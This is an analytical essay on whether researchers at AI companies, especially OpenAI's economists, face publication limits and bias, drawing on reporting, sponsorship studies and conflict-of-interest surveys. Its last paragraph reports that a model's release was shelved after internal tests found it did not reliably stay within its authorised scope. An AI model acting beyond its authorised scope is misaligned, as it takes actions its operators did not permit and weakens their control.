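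Helen Toner, the OpenAI director whom Altman reprimanded in 2023, also co-wrote *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*. That paper asked developers in general to make claims that others could verify, and no one has reported that OpenAI objected to her part in it. The paper that angered Altman was about a similar problem, but it discussed OpenAI by name.

Toner and two colleagues published *Decoding Intentions* in October 2023. They studied how governments and companies can make a promise believable by doing something that would hurt them if they broke it. They credited OpenAI for publishing a system card with GPT-4, but wrote that ChatGPT's earlier launch had overshadowed such efforts and pushed competitors to hurry. They praised Anthropic for holding back its own chatbot. Fortune called the criticism of OpenAI implicit, and it was a small part of a long academic paper.

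According to The New York Times, Altman told colleagues in an email that the paper was dangerous for OpenAI because the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer regulator, was investigating the company's use of data, and that criticism from a director carried a lot of weight. Toner defended it as an academic analysis. She later said Altman had then misled other directors to try to get her off the board. The board dismissed Altman that November, but he returned within days, and Toner gave up her seat.

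Altman objected to the paper's message, since he would hardly have reprimanded Toner for a paper that ranked OpenAI above Anthropic. He did have an argument, because directors have duties to the organisation they oversee, a regulator could have quoted Toner against OpenAI, and Altman could fairly have expected a warning before the paper came out.

Georgetown paid Toner's salary, and she had a vote on whether Altman kept his job. A staff economist has far less protection, so employees had more reason than she did to avoid such comparisons. But Toner voted to remove Altman, so her account of his later conduct comes from an opponent. We also cannot infer from a single dispute with a director how OpenAI treated ordinary manuscripts.

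### The economists' complaint

The most direct accusation against OpenAI came from its economic research team. The four unnamed sources in WIRED's December 2025 report said the company had become reluctant to publish research on the economic harm AI might do. According to Gizmodo's summary of the report, data on the jobs AI might replace was one example of what had become harder to release.

The four sources said this reluctance had contributed to the departure of at least two members of the team. Gizmodo wrote that two employees had quit over the conflict, which is a stronger claim, since "contributed" leaves room for other motives. WIRED named only one of the two, Tom Cunningham, who left in September 2025 and now works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. He declined to comment to WIRED.

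In his parting message, Cunningham described a tension between serious research and advocacy, which is a weaker claim than saying that advocacy had taken over. He could have written this if managers were rejecting papers, or if they were asking economists to spend half their time on briefings for legislators. The sources said he had concluded that it was hard to publish high-quality research at OpenAI, which supports the more serious reading, but the full message would make his meaning much clearer.

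Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered the concerns in a staff memo obtained by WIRED. He wrote that OpenAI should discuss hard subjects, but that it should build solutions as well as raise problems. He argued that OpenAI was releasing AI, not just studying it, so people expected it to take responsibility for the results.

As a standard for publishing research, Kwon's position would make unfavourable findings harder to publish, though it sounds reasonable and a company that sells a product does have duties that a university lacks. An economist who found that ChatGPT saves workers an hour a day would have no problem to solve and could publish at once, but one who found that it lowers the pay of junior staff would first need a remedy, and economists have long been looking for good remedies for technological unemployment. Bad news would come out later and less often, even if nobody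 wanted to hide it. Kwon did not say that every paper needed a solution, so this is a risk in his argument and does not prove what reviewers did.

WIRED also reported that Chatterji answered to Chris Lehane, a former political strategist who runs OpenAI's policy and lobbying work as chief global affairs officer. The economists had previously answered to Brundage, a researcher. The new arrangement put them under the executive responsible for OpenAI's public position, which their findings might contradict. He could influence them without editing a draft, because an economist's manager also decides on projects, budgets and promotions.

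The team's reporting line may have changed since. OpenAI's job advertisement *Economist*, online in July 2026, listed a post on the team under Finance, although that could simply be how the company sorts its vacancies. On its website, OpenAI filed economic publications from April, June and September 2026 under Global Affairs, one from July under Company, and a data release from October under Research. These labels at least show that Global Affairs, the department in charge of lobbying, was still presenting much of the economists' work.

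An OpenAI spokesperson told WIRED that the team's scope had expanded and that its economists studied where AI might cause disruption as well as where it brought benefits. The team could have taken on more subjects and still found it harder to publish bad news about them.

The four sources agree, but they may have worked together, and they may include the employees who left. WIRED did not identify a blocked study, so the case is weaker than that of Google's paper on recommendation systems, where Reuters could compare a draft with the published version. It is stronger than Brundage's complaint in that the sources said which kind of finding had become difficult to publish. Outsiders can partly check that claim against what the economists released.

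### Economic research before the complaint

OpenAI's best-known economic paper is *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), which Tyna Eloundou, Pamela Mishkin and two colleagues wrote when Mishkin's unit was still part of Brundage's organisation. They estimated that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80% of US workers, and at least half of the tasks of about 19%. They measured exposure, meaning whether a model could substantially speed up a task, and made no claim about how many people would lose their jobs, but newspapers read the paper as a warning. It was also good publicity for OpenAI because it suggested that language models were relevant to four-fifths of workers.

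Cunningham co-authored the team's next major study, which came out in September 2025, the month he left. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's First Study On ChatGPT Usage*, which quotes Ars Technica, it was the first paper on the subject based on direct access to OpenAI's internal user data. The economists released it through the National Bureau of Economic Research with David Deming of Harvard. According to DESIblitz, about 49% of messages asked for information or advice, and more than 70% of use was unrelated to work. The economists wrote that the resulting gains in welfare "could be substantial".

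Chatterji drew a reassuring conclusion about jobs. In Route Fifty's *OpenAI researchers see current chatbot use supporting — not replacing — workers* (2025), he compared ChatGPT to the internet, which most people use at work to look things up and to help them make decisions. He acknowledged that there would still be changes and disruption. But even an accurate study of people who use ChatGPT can reveal little about whether it replaces workers, the question that worried the public most. If a firm stops hiring copywriters because a manager now drafts the text with ChatGPT, the manager's messages look like those of a worker getting help, and the copywriters the firm did not hire do not appear in the data.

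OpenAI followed it in December 2025, the month of WIRED's report, with a study of its business customers. It surveyed workers at these companies and asked them to estimate how much time AI saved them. Respondents reported saving 40 to 60 minutes on a typical day, and three-quarters said AI had made their work faster or better. Such a survey can't show how many workers a company had decided it no longer needed.

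From 2023 to 2025, the focus of the team's main publications moved from which jobs AI could affect to how customers used and valued OpenAI's products. This fits what WIRED's sources described, but it could also simply reflect the data available. ChatGPT had been public for only four months when *GPTs are GPTs* appeared, so the economists had little usage to study. By 2025 they had one of the richest datasets in their field, and most economists would have wanted to use it.

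### The output of 2026

OpenAI published a great deal of economic research in 2026. Much of it belongs to OpenAI Signals, a recurring set of statistics on ChatGPT use, which OpenAI presents as a way to bring transparency to a debate full of speculation and anecdotes. The Signals findings are mostly about growth. The *2026Q1 update*, for example, reported that more kinds of people, in more countries, were using ChatGPT for recurring tasks.

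Another series, Work at the Frontier, covers the content of people's jobs. OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026) analysed more than 800,000 messages from US users and classified 43.5% of the occupation-specific ones as tasks that belong to an occupation other than the user's. A salesperson can explore customer data that an analyst might once have handled, and a marketer can fix a website without waiting for a developer. OpenAI described this as workers expanding their roles, but the analyst and the developer might describe it as losing work. OpenAI could have used the same figure to lead a paper on which occupations are losing tasks to their colleagues. A follow-up that September, *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026), again stressed that jobs could broaden.

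The series also includes a study of freelancers with Upwork, a freelance marketplace. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* (2026) summarises the results as shifting demand, new combinations of skills, and larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects. UCLA Anderson Review describes outside research on nearly 50,000 Upwork freelancers between early 2021 and early 2026 that gives more weight to people who may lose. It found signs that AI makes skilled and less experienced freelancers more interchangeable, which takes away part of the advantage of strong credentials. Both sets of results could be correct, because "shifting demand" implies that demand fell for some freelancers, but OpenAI chose to put the growing budgets in its summary.

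OpenAI's *The "How" and "Why"* explains how the company's economists choose their projects and says that they study layoffs, growth and the distribution of economic power. The economists promise to measure and inform without overclaiming. The range of topics makes it harder to argue that OpenAI has banned unfavourable subjects, but readers still need to see the findings.

The clearest example of an unfavourable finding comes from *The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, April 2026). Richmond sorted more than 900 US occupations by whether AI can do a meaningful share of the work, whether a person is still essential to it, and whether a cheaper service would attract enough extra demand to keep the same number of people employed. Jobs that score badly on all three criteria make up 18% of employment, and Richmond classed their short-term risk of automation as relatively high. Another 24%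 still need people but may see employment decline, because each worker can do more and demand does not grow enough. About 12% could grow, and 46% should change less in the short term.

OpenAI applied the framework to about 148 million jobs, of which roughly 62 million fall into the two categories under pressure. Richmond insisted that these categories are not forecasts of job losses. Even so, the report disproves the strongest version of the accusation, that OpenAI no longer publishes unfavourable economic findings. It does not disprove the milder version, that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish them, because WIRED's sources were describing the period before December 2025. The report came out more than four months after the accusation, and OpenAI may have released it partly because people were watching. The economists may equally have started work on it long before the accusation.

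Richmond's method also calls for caution. The researchers asked GPT-5.4, one of OpenAI's own models, to judge whether each occupation needs a person and to estimate how much more of its output people would buy if the price fell by 10%. Richmond called the second set of estimates rough and checked some of them against published research. The framework starts with highly exposed jobs, which make up 54% of the total, and uses the other two questions to separate out those under less threat. This is sensible economics, since AI may be able to do a task without replacing the person who does it, but it means the number of jobs counted as threatened can only be smaller than the number counted as exposed.

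Richmond's report says that the 24% of jobs in this group "may see declining employment". OpenAI's own summary of the report, *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), which the company filed under Global Affairs, says the same group is "likely to reorganize rather than disappear". The summary mentions that AI could reduce the labour needed for some activities, but it omits that employment in this group may fall. Anyone who read only the summary would remember the 18% as the bad news and miss a larger group whose prospects are also poor. OpenAI presented its report on the European Union even more positively, under the title *Mapping Europe’s AI Workforce Opportunity*.

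Elsewhere in the summary, OpenAI was candid about the risks to workers. It named data-entry clerks, telemarketers and proofreaders among those at risk. It also warned that AI may already be having an effect despite the lack of a clear link so far between exposure and unemployment, because the damage might appear first in hiring or wages. It suggested early-warning systems and help for workers who have to change jobs. This is close to the kind of research Kwon had asked for, which presents a problem together with possible solutions.

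Journalists disagreed about whether the 18% was good or bad news. Morningstar's *Even OpenAI's top economist thinks the AI job apocalypse is overstated* reported that "just 18%" of jobs were at higher risk, and mistakenly added that even these were more likely to change or expand than disappear. Richmond had said that about highly exposed jobs in general. National Review's *A More Nuanced Analysis of AI's Effect on Jobs* described the same figure as "nearly 1 in 5". Anyone counting OpenAI's favourable and unfavourable papers will have to decide which kind this report was.

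There is also an innocent reason why strong unfavourable findings are scarce. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* argues that language models have been in commercial use only a short time, and that lasting effects would probably take years to appear in employment data. It advises scepticism about even the best results so far. An honest economist at OpenAI might have looked for job losses and found nothing solid enough to publish.

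Outsiders can now check part of the work. In October 2026, OpenAI released data on 165 kinds of work activity in nearly 100 countries alongside *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026), and researchers can match the data with other economic statistics. OpenAI still decides what to measure, but it cannot stop an outside economist from publishing an unwelcome result based on these figures. The dataset's suggested citation, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI Signals v3.0*, still credits Cunningham for his work a year after he left, despite his dispute with the company.

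### Anthropic's warnings about jobs

Not every developer wants the public to hear good news about employment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. Richmond gave no forecast of job losses.

Amodei may well believe his warning, but it could also help Anthropic. Investors and customers could take it as a sign that the technology is powerful enough to do the work of professionals, and it suits a company that presents itself as the responsible developer and asks for regulation. In October 2025 David Sacks, who was advising the White House on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to get rules that would favour it. Whether or not he was right about the motive, making an alarming claim doesn't prove that the speaker is independent of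 the company's interests.

Amodei gave his forecast in an interview, not as a research finding, so it cannot be compared directly with papers from OpenAI's economists. Research by Anthropic's own economists is a better comparison. In 2026, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory reported finding no systematic rise in unemployment among the workers most exposed to AI, although there were signs that firms were hiring fewer young people in exposed occupations. Anthropic published these findings even though they were much less dramatic than its chief executive's prediction.

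Limits on what researchers can publish therefore have to be judged against each company's own message. If OpenAI tells legislators that AI will mostly help workers, a paper about layoffs is the most likely to meet resistance there. At Anthropic, it might be a paper showing that AI has had very little effect on jobs so far. Amodei's warnings are therefore poor evidence that Anthropic's economists have more freedom than OpenAI's. The paper by Massenkoff and McCrory is better evidence, though it is only one paper.

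### Why the published papers cannot settle the question

Selective publication means releasing favourable findings more often than unfavourable ones. In a hypothetical example, a company's economists complete 20 studies, ten favourable to its message and ten unfavourable. Reviewers release 90% of the favourable studies and 50% of the unfavourable ones, so the public sees nine favourable and five unfavourable studies. Unfavourable studies make up half of the research but only about 36% of what is published. Even if all 14 papers were accurate, a reader who relied on them would be too optimistic.

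Now suppose that the economists completed only those 14 studies and that reviewers released every one. The public would see exactly the same papers. Other histories would produce them too, including one in which the company suppressed nearly all the bad news and another in which it held back good news:

| What the reviewers did | Favourable studies: completed | Favourable studies: released | Unfavourable studies: completed | Unfavourable studies: released |
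|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred favourable results | 10 | 9 | 10 | 5 |
| Released everything | 9 | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| Blocked most unfavourable results | 9 | 9 | 50 | 5 |
| Blocked most favourable results | 45 | 9 | 5 | 5 |

If economists complete *F* favourable and *U* unfavourable studies, and reviewers release them at rates *p* and *q* respectively, the public sees *pF* favourable and *qU* unfavourable studies. Readers cannot work out four unknown numbers from those two totals. But if the company disclosed the release rates, readers could divide by them to recover the original counts. In the first case, nine divided by 0.9 and five divided by 0.5 both give ten, so the original research was evenly balanced.

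Even a close reading of OpenAI's publications cannot establish whether the company held back unfavorable findings. The publications contain more good news than bad, as WIRED's sources would predict, but the same would be true if OpenAI had released everything and happened to find more good news.

A log of submitted manuscripts, with dates, decisions and the reviewers' reasons, would help a great deal. It would still miss self-censorship, because economists may drop work before submitting a draft. The record therefore has to begin when someone proposes a project, before anybody knows the result. Medical researchers register clinical trials in advance for the same reason. OpenAI would also need to keep the drafts, because a reviewer can approve a paper after removing its most important paragraph, and the log would show the paper only as released.

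An independent person would have to sort the findings into favourable and unfavourable without knowing which ones the company had released. The reaction to Richmond's 18% suggests that people could disagree a lot about how to sort them. OpenAI could let an outside auditor do the sorting in confidence and publish only the totals, without disclosing any secrets.

Even complete records might leave some doubt, because the team is small and produces few papers. If reviewers ignored the findings and picked 14 of the 20 studies at random, they would still release nine or more of the favourable ones about 7% of the time. The reviewers' written comments would be more useful than the totals. For example, one email asking an economist to hold a paper until after a vote in Congress would be better evidence of a messaging limit than several years of publication counts.

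## Bias in company research and distrust of it

Brundage wrote in his essay that working at OpenAI had biased his analysis and affected how people received what he said. Either can be true without the other. An economist at a frontier developer may soften a conclusion so slightly that every reader trusts it, while members of Congress don't read a colleague's careful paper because an AI company published it. A biased researcher needs different incentives and perhaps different colleagues, but one whom readers wrongly distrust needs only a new employer or a way for readers to check the work. Selective publication is a separate problem, because reviewers can distort the public record even if every author is impartial.

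### How a researcher becomes biased

Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025) write in *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* that a researcher can favour a sponsor honestly, just as a regulator can favour large companies without being corrupt. They point to motivated reasoning, which includes examining unwelcome results more closely than welcome ones. Suppose an economist at an AI company finds that wages fell in occupations that use its product. She checks the data again and tries other definitions of exposure until one makes the fall disappear. Each check is reasonable, but she would have stopped after the first result if wages had risen.

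Bias can also enter through the choice of research question, which comes earlier and is harder for readers to notice. OpenAI's economists, for example, have written largely about ChatGPT's users, on whom they have the best data. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss et al., 2025) compared safety papers from five large AI companies and six US universities. It found that the companies were concentrating more on aligning and testing models before release, and giving less attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias. Companies have good reasons to test models before release, but a legislator who read only their papers would learn little about what happens afterwards.

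Framing then affects what readers remember, as when OpenAI described workers who took on other occupations' tasks as expanding their roles.

Among the sources of bias, Brundage emphasised loyalty. A researcher who has lunch with the people who launched a product knows what they worried about and is likely to give them the benefit of the doubt. Sometimes she will be right to, because she knows facts that outsiders don't, but she may not be able to tell whether a kinder judgement comes from knowledge or friendship.

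Money probably biases company researchers less directly than critics suppose. If a researcher holds $2 million in company shares and a licensing law would reduce the company's value by 5%, the law would cost her $100,000. But one paper hardly changes the chance that the law passes, so she would gain very little by slanting her work. Her next promotion is a more immediate concern, especially if her manager runs the company's lobbying. Barrios and colleagues cite a 2013 finding by their co-author Luigi Zingales that economists who had served on a corporate board were four times as likely as others to reject the claim that typical chief executives are overpaid. Serving on a board may have changed their views, or companies may have chosen economists who already held this view. Similarly, people who take a job at OpenAI probably approved of its approach before they joined.

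A conflict of interest does not always lead to bias. *Does Conflict of Interest Lead to Biased Coverage?* (DellaVigna and Hermle, 2014) examined film reviews in newspapers and magazines that shared an owner with a film studio, and found no evidence that reviewers favoured the owner's films. Readers can see a film and quickly learn whether a critic misled them, which gives the critic a strong reason to be honest. But it may take ten years to learn whether a policy researcher correctly predicted the effects of a licensing law.

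### Evidence of real bias

The largest body of evidence comes from medicine. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, which Lundh and colleagues updated in 2017, reviewed 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers covered more than 8,000 trials. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the sponsor's product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 of every 100 independent studies had favourable results, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

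Poor methods did not explain the difference. Lundh and colleagues found that sponsored and independent studies were similar in how they assigned patients to treatments, whether they concealed the assignment, how well they followed patients up, and whether they reported outcomes selectively. Sponsored studies did better on blinding, or keeping patients or doctors from knowing who received which treatment. The standard checklists do not cover the choice of comparison, so a company can pass all these checks and still get a flattering result by testing its drug against a weak competitor.

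A more innocent explanation is that companies pay for expensive trials only when they already expect the drug to work. This could account for some of the favourable results, but not for Cochrane's further finding that conclusions matched results less often in sponsored studies (risk ratio 0.83, from six papers). *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found that independent researchers measured larger benefits from these cholesterol drugs in animals, yet 18 of 19 sponsored studies reached a favourable conclusion, compared with 21 of 28 independent ones. With so few studies, the difference in conclusions could just about be chance.

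Policy papers consist largely of conclusions, so a difference in conclusions matters more for them than a difference in results. Review articles, which summarise and interpret other people's studies, are the closest thing in medicine to a policy paper. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* looked at reviews of artificially sweetened drinks and body weight. Three of the four reviews sponsored by the sweetener industry were favourable, compared with one of 23 without an industry sponsor. Four reviews are too few to estimate the size of the effect.

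Bias also seems to grow when researchers have more choices to make. Barrios and colleagues combined 53 articles on sponsorship in medicine and found that sponsored studies were on average 1.4 times as likely to report statistically significant findings that benefited the sponsor. The gap was much smaller in randomised trials, where researchers normally fix the plan in advance. In observational studies, where they have to decide whom to compare and what to adjust for, the odds of such a finding were 22.4 times as high with industry sponsorship. Someone writing a policy paper has even more choices to make than someone running an observational study.

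Central banks are a closer comparison for in-house policy research because their economists evaluate their own employer's decisions. *Fifty Shades of QE* (2021), by Fabo and colleagues, compared estimates of the effects of quantitative easing, in which central banks buy bonds to stimulate the economy. Barrios and colleagues report that the standardised peak effect on output was 0.28 in papers with central bank authors and 0.11 in other papers. Every central bank paper found a significant effect, compared with half of the others. Fabo and colleagues also found that central bank researchers who reported larger effects had better careers afterwards, and that bank managers were substantially involved in producing the research. Central bank economists may have used better data or models, which could explain part of the gap. Still, this is the best evidence that Brundage was right to suspect himself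 of bias, since it concerns salaried experts with no product to sell.

### How much readers discount

Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012), in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, tested whether doctors distrust company-funded trials. They approached 503 US internists, and 269 responded. Each doctor read summaries of trials of three invented drugs. The researchers randomly varied each trial's rigour and its funding statement, which named a pharmaceutical company, the National Institutes of Health (NIH, a US government agency) or no funder. The doctors then rated the trial's rigour, their confidence in its conclusion and how likely they were to prescribe the drug.

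A trial's rigour affected doctors' willingness to prescribe more than its funder did. Scientific American's *Can the Source of Funding for Medical Research Affect the Results?* reports that doctors were nearly five times as likely to give a higher score for willingness to prescribe when the trial was rigorous than when it was weak. Industry funding reduced the odds of a higher score by about a third compared with no funding statement (odds ratio 0.68), and by about half compared with NIH funding (0.52). The comparison with no funding statement is the better measure of distrust, because NIH grants are hard to win and doctors may have treated one as a mark of quality. The industry statement also said that the lead author was a consultant to the company, so distrust of the funder cannot be separated from distrust of the author.

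The Petrie-Flom Center (2012), a health law centre at Harvard, reported that Kesselheim and colleagues were concerned because the doctors discounted strong industry trials as well as weak ones. Kesselheim and colleagues thought that doctors should judge a trial mainly by its methods. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* argues that the doctors may have been rational, because readers of a well-designed trial still cannot see whether the company withheld data or left other trials unpublished. However, doctors cannot work out from a few scandals how large the discount should be. Not every experiment has found a large discount. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a randomised trial with general practitioners, found no evidence that such disclosures greatly affected their confidence in the conclusions.

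Barrios and colleagues studied distrust of economics. In 2023 they contacted 3,051 leading academic economists, of whom 18% responded, and 12,336 others, of whom 8% responded. The polling firm YouGov added 1,500 members of the US public. Respondents read nine short descriptions of findings, seven of them in economics, and said how much they believed each one. They then learned about a conflict of interest and said how much it changed their trust.

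The disclosure reduced trust by 28% on average. For the economics findings, trust fell by 34% among the public, 29% among ordinary economists and 25% among leading economists. The exact percentages depend partly on Barrios and colleagues' choice to count "somewhat" less trust as a 20% fall and "seriously" less as a 50% fall. Comparisons between conflicts are more reliable because the researchers used the same conversion for every conflict.

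Trust fell most, by 52%, when respondents learned that a credit card company had supplied the data for a paper and could review it before release. It rose by 12% among respondents who were told instead that the company had given up this right. The authors in this example did not work for the company, and readers may react differently to in-house research. But readers who object to review by a company that only supplied data are unlikely to object less when the company also pays the author's salary.

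Barrios and colleagues estimated how much less a conflicted paper is worth than the same paper without a conflict. The fall in trust after disclosure understates this, because a reader who expects many papers to be conflicted is already sceptical of all of them. If *r* is the fall in trust and *λ* is the share of papers that readers expect to be conflicted, the full discount is *r* / (1 − *λ*(1 − *r*)). They found possible conflicts in 39% of papers in the *American Economic Review*. Using that share for *λ* and 0.28 for *r* gives a discount of 39%. A reply in ProMarket accepts the logic but questions the assumption about how common conflicts are. That assumption greatly affects the result, since the same fall in trust would imply a discount of 66% if readers expected 80% of papers to be conflicted. The reasoning also implies that independent researchers lose some trust because of other people's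 conflicts, since readers who can't tell who is conflicted trust everyone a little less.

People may act differently from how they answer surveys. *Do Conflict of Interests Disclosures Work?* found that medical articles with disclosed conflicts received fewer expert recommendations, and that disclosing a conflict reduced citations of the author's earlier work. Barrios and colleagues put the fall in recommendations at 7% to 16.5%. They also found no difference in citations between papers with and without conflicts in two economics journals.

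They also tested whether the distrust was justified by putting the central bank results into their model. In the model, a rational reader should lose about as much trust as respondents reported losing. This suggests that readers are about right on average, though a reader who knows only the author's employer will still trust the most careful company researchers too little.

### Applying this to AI policy

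A frontier developer's preferred policy is much harder to identify than a drug company's preferred result. Licensing, for example, could either hurt OpenAI or protect it, so critics and supporters could disagree about whether an OpenAI paper in favour of licensing served the company. A count of favourable conclusions, like the one Lundh and colleagues made for drugs, would therefore be difficult to do fairly.

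Readers also have to trust a drug trial because they cannot repeat it, whereas they can judge some policy arguments for themselves. If an OpenAI researcher argues from public facts that governments can monitor large purchases of chips, readers can judge the argument by its premises, whoever wrote it. If she says that internal data show little harm to workers, readers have to trust both her and the company that chose the data. Barrios and colleagues found a similar difference in an example about a ride-sharing company. Trust fell by 20% when respondents learned that a study used private data and rose by 4% when they learned it used public data.

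Their respondents believed that nearly all the findings came from good peer-reviewed journals. Many company policy papers appear only on the company's website, so readers may trust them less from the start. In 2025, the Pew Research Center found that more than half of both US adults and the AI experts it surveyed had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Experts at universities were more doubtful than those at private companies. Pew asked about companies' conduct, not their research, and someone who distrusts OpenAI's products might still believe its economists. Legislators may also listen to a company's researchers to learn what the company will accept, even if they doubt the findings.

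### Whether leaving helps

Someone who resigns from OpenAI no longer depends on it for promotion or sends it manuscripts for approval. Since respondents reacted so badly to a company's right of review, freedom from it may improve a researcher's credibility more than any other part of leaving.

Researchers who leave a company may still own shares in it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned from OpenAI in 2024, said that his equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Former employees of a private company usually cannot sell their shares until the company permits a sale, and until then they have the same financial interest in its value as current employees with as many shares. Selling only some of the shares may do little to increase readers' trust. In the survey by Barrios and colleagues, a $10,000 consulting fee reduced trust by 37% and a $1 million fee by 44%, so the existence of a payment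 mattered far more to respondents than its size.

Past paid work can also reduce trust. The same respondents read about an economist who had once testified as an expert for a private company in a merger case. Their trust in the economist's later paper on mergers fell by 36% when they learned that the economist had been paid $400,000 for the testimony. It fell by 21% when the economist had earned the same amount testifying for the US Department of Justice. Former OpenAI employees can therefore expect some readers to trust their research less because of their old job. Readers may also wonder whether a former employee wants to return or hopes to advise companies for a fee.

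Friendships outlast a job too, and a bitter departure can produce bias in the other direction. If OpenAI mainly attracts people who already agree with it, they will keep those opinions when they leave. A former employee may also be a poor judge of how much bias remains. Experts seem to notice conflicts of interest more readily in other people's fields than in their own. Barrios and colleagues asked economists about a paper on trading strategies whose author had received $1 million in consulting fees. The payment reduced trust by 15% among financial economists and by 36% among economists who study competition between firms. For a paper on mergers, trust fell less among the competition economists.

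Researchers who leave for other funders face new conflicts of interest. *Scientific American* reports that Jeffrey Drazen, then editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, responded to Kesselheim's study by pointing out that researchers with government grants also want promotion and recognition. Barrios and colleagues cite a finding that estimates of the benefits of public spending were 33% larger in government-financed research than in unfunded research. A foundation that worries about AI catastrophes may likewise be slower to renew the grant of a researcher who concludes that such catastrophes are unlikely.

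OpenAI's offer to support Brundage's next project without reviewing its publications would have removed the condition that respondents disliked most. But a research grant from an interested company still reduced trust by 34% on average, so he had reason to hesitate, and readers may reasonably ask about the funding rules of the institute he later founded. Drug trials also suggest that taking a company's money is different from working for it. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that 91.5% of industry-sponsored trials with an industry-affiliated author favoured the sponsor, compared with 78.8% of those without one. The second figure is still high, and some of the gap may exist because companies assign their own staff to the most promising drugs.

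Employees who leave also give up an advantage, because people may more readily believe someone who speaks against their employer's interest than an outsider. Brundage was still on OpenAI's payroll when he wrote that it was not ready for AGI, which made the statement more surprising than it would have been from a longstanding critic.

Evidence from Barrios and colleagues only partly supports this idea. Economists' trust rose by 4% when an author who had written a book in favour of higher taxes found no benefit from them, but the public's trust fell by 19% whatever the author found. In the ride-sharing example, respondents trusted findings from private data less than the same findings from public data, by 27% when the results favoured the industry and by 13% when they did not.

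Publication review weakens the advantage further. If OpenAI could have blocked a critical paper but did not, a sceptical reader may decide that the criticism was harmless or that the company wanted to look open-minded. An employee's criticism is most persuasive when the employer could not have stopped it, but OpenAI's rules usually allow the company to stop a research paper.

### Urgency and the charge of hype

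Brundage gave no example of the charge of hype he hoped to escape by leaving, but it is reasonable to be suspicious when a company says that AI is improving quickly. Fast progress attracts investors, customers and recruits, so a company has reason to announce it whether or not it is happening. The announcement is therefore very weak evidence of how fast AI is improving, but the company's motive for making it is no reason to conclude that progress is slow.

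Distrust weakens surprising claims more than expected ones. The model Barrios and colleagues use can illustrate this with example figures. Suppose a study has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm, and that bias turns 30% of would-be negative results into positive ones. A reader who gave the claim a 50% chance of being true should raise that to 94% after a positive result from an unbiased author, but only to 72% if the author is biased. For a reader who started at 20%, the figures are 80% and 39%. Bias therefore reduces credibility by about a quarter with the first reader and about half with the second. Brundage most needed to persuade policymakers who thought powerful AI was far away, and an OpenAI affiliation would have reduced his credibility most with them.

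However, Brundage's essay also gives sceptics a reason to question his claim about urgency. He wrote that "feeling the AGI", an expression for taking the prospect of AGI seriously, is easier in industry, though he did not know exactly why. He believed that employees and outsiders had nearly the same systems to go on. If so, something other than access to better systems was making employees more convinced. They may have understood the evidence better because they worked with it every day, or they may have picked up the conviction from one another. In the second case, the claim about urgency is an example of the bias that he wanted to escape, and he still had that bias after he left.

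Brundage had another reason to stress urgency. He had once told effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible, that forecasting AI was not necessarily the best use of their time, since many policies made sense on any timetable. He changed his mind because he thought most policymakers would not act unless they felt some urgency, though he added that the urgency had to be real. But an advocate who needs people to believe in fast progress is open to much the same suspicion as a company that profits from it, and Brundage also expected some critics to dismiss him over his ties to effective altruism.

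His remedy was to rely on measurements of what AI systems can do and on projections from them. This answers the charge of hype better than resigning does, because other people can repeat a test on a public model without trusting whoever ran it first. It works less well for models that only the developer can use. An experimenter could test how much credibility resigning adds by showing congressional staff the same forecast attributed to a current OpenAI employee, a former one or a university researcher. If staff trusted the former employee no more than the current one, Brundage would have gained freedom to publish but little credibility.

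## The access and influence a researcher gives up by leaving

A policy researcher at a frontier developer can try a model before the public does, study how customers use it, ask an engineer why it failed a test, and learn what the company plans to build next. She can also tell executives that their plan is bad. Brundage gave up most of this when he resigned. How much he lost depends on how far the public's access and knowledge lag behind the company's, and on what executives do with the advice they receive.

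### Unreleased models

In 2024, Brundage saw no large gap between the capabilities inside the companies and those available to the public, although he expected to lose some information about the state of the art. His judgement about the gap looks much less reliable two years later. In October 2026, according to The Next Web, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released. In *AI #189*, the blogger Zvi reported that OpenAI had solved 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, along with many others, using an average of three hours of "Pro-level" computing per question.

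Mathematicians elsewhere could check the proofs, but they could not test the model on their own problems or find out how often it produced convincing proofs that were wrong. A forecaster would want both kinds of evidence. The unreleased model may also have been unusually far ahead in mathematics, so we cannot infer the general size of the gap from the manuscripts.

Although the gap has grown, the same release helps outsiders argue for urgency, the argument Brundage most wanted to make. He thought public facts were enough to justify urgency in 2024, and an independent researcher can now also cite hundreds of manuscripts as evidence that AI is improving quickly.

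OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 as the next version of its most capable public model. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Zvi, in *AI #188*, attributed the decision to alignment failures, meaning that the model did not behave as its developers intended. OpenAI offered a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol, instead, and had released GPT-6.2 Astra by the time of Zvi's *AI #195* in November.

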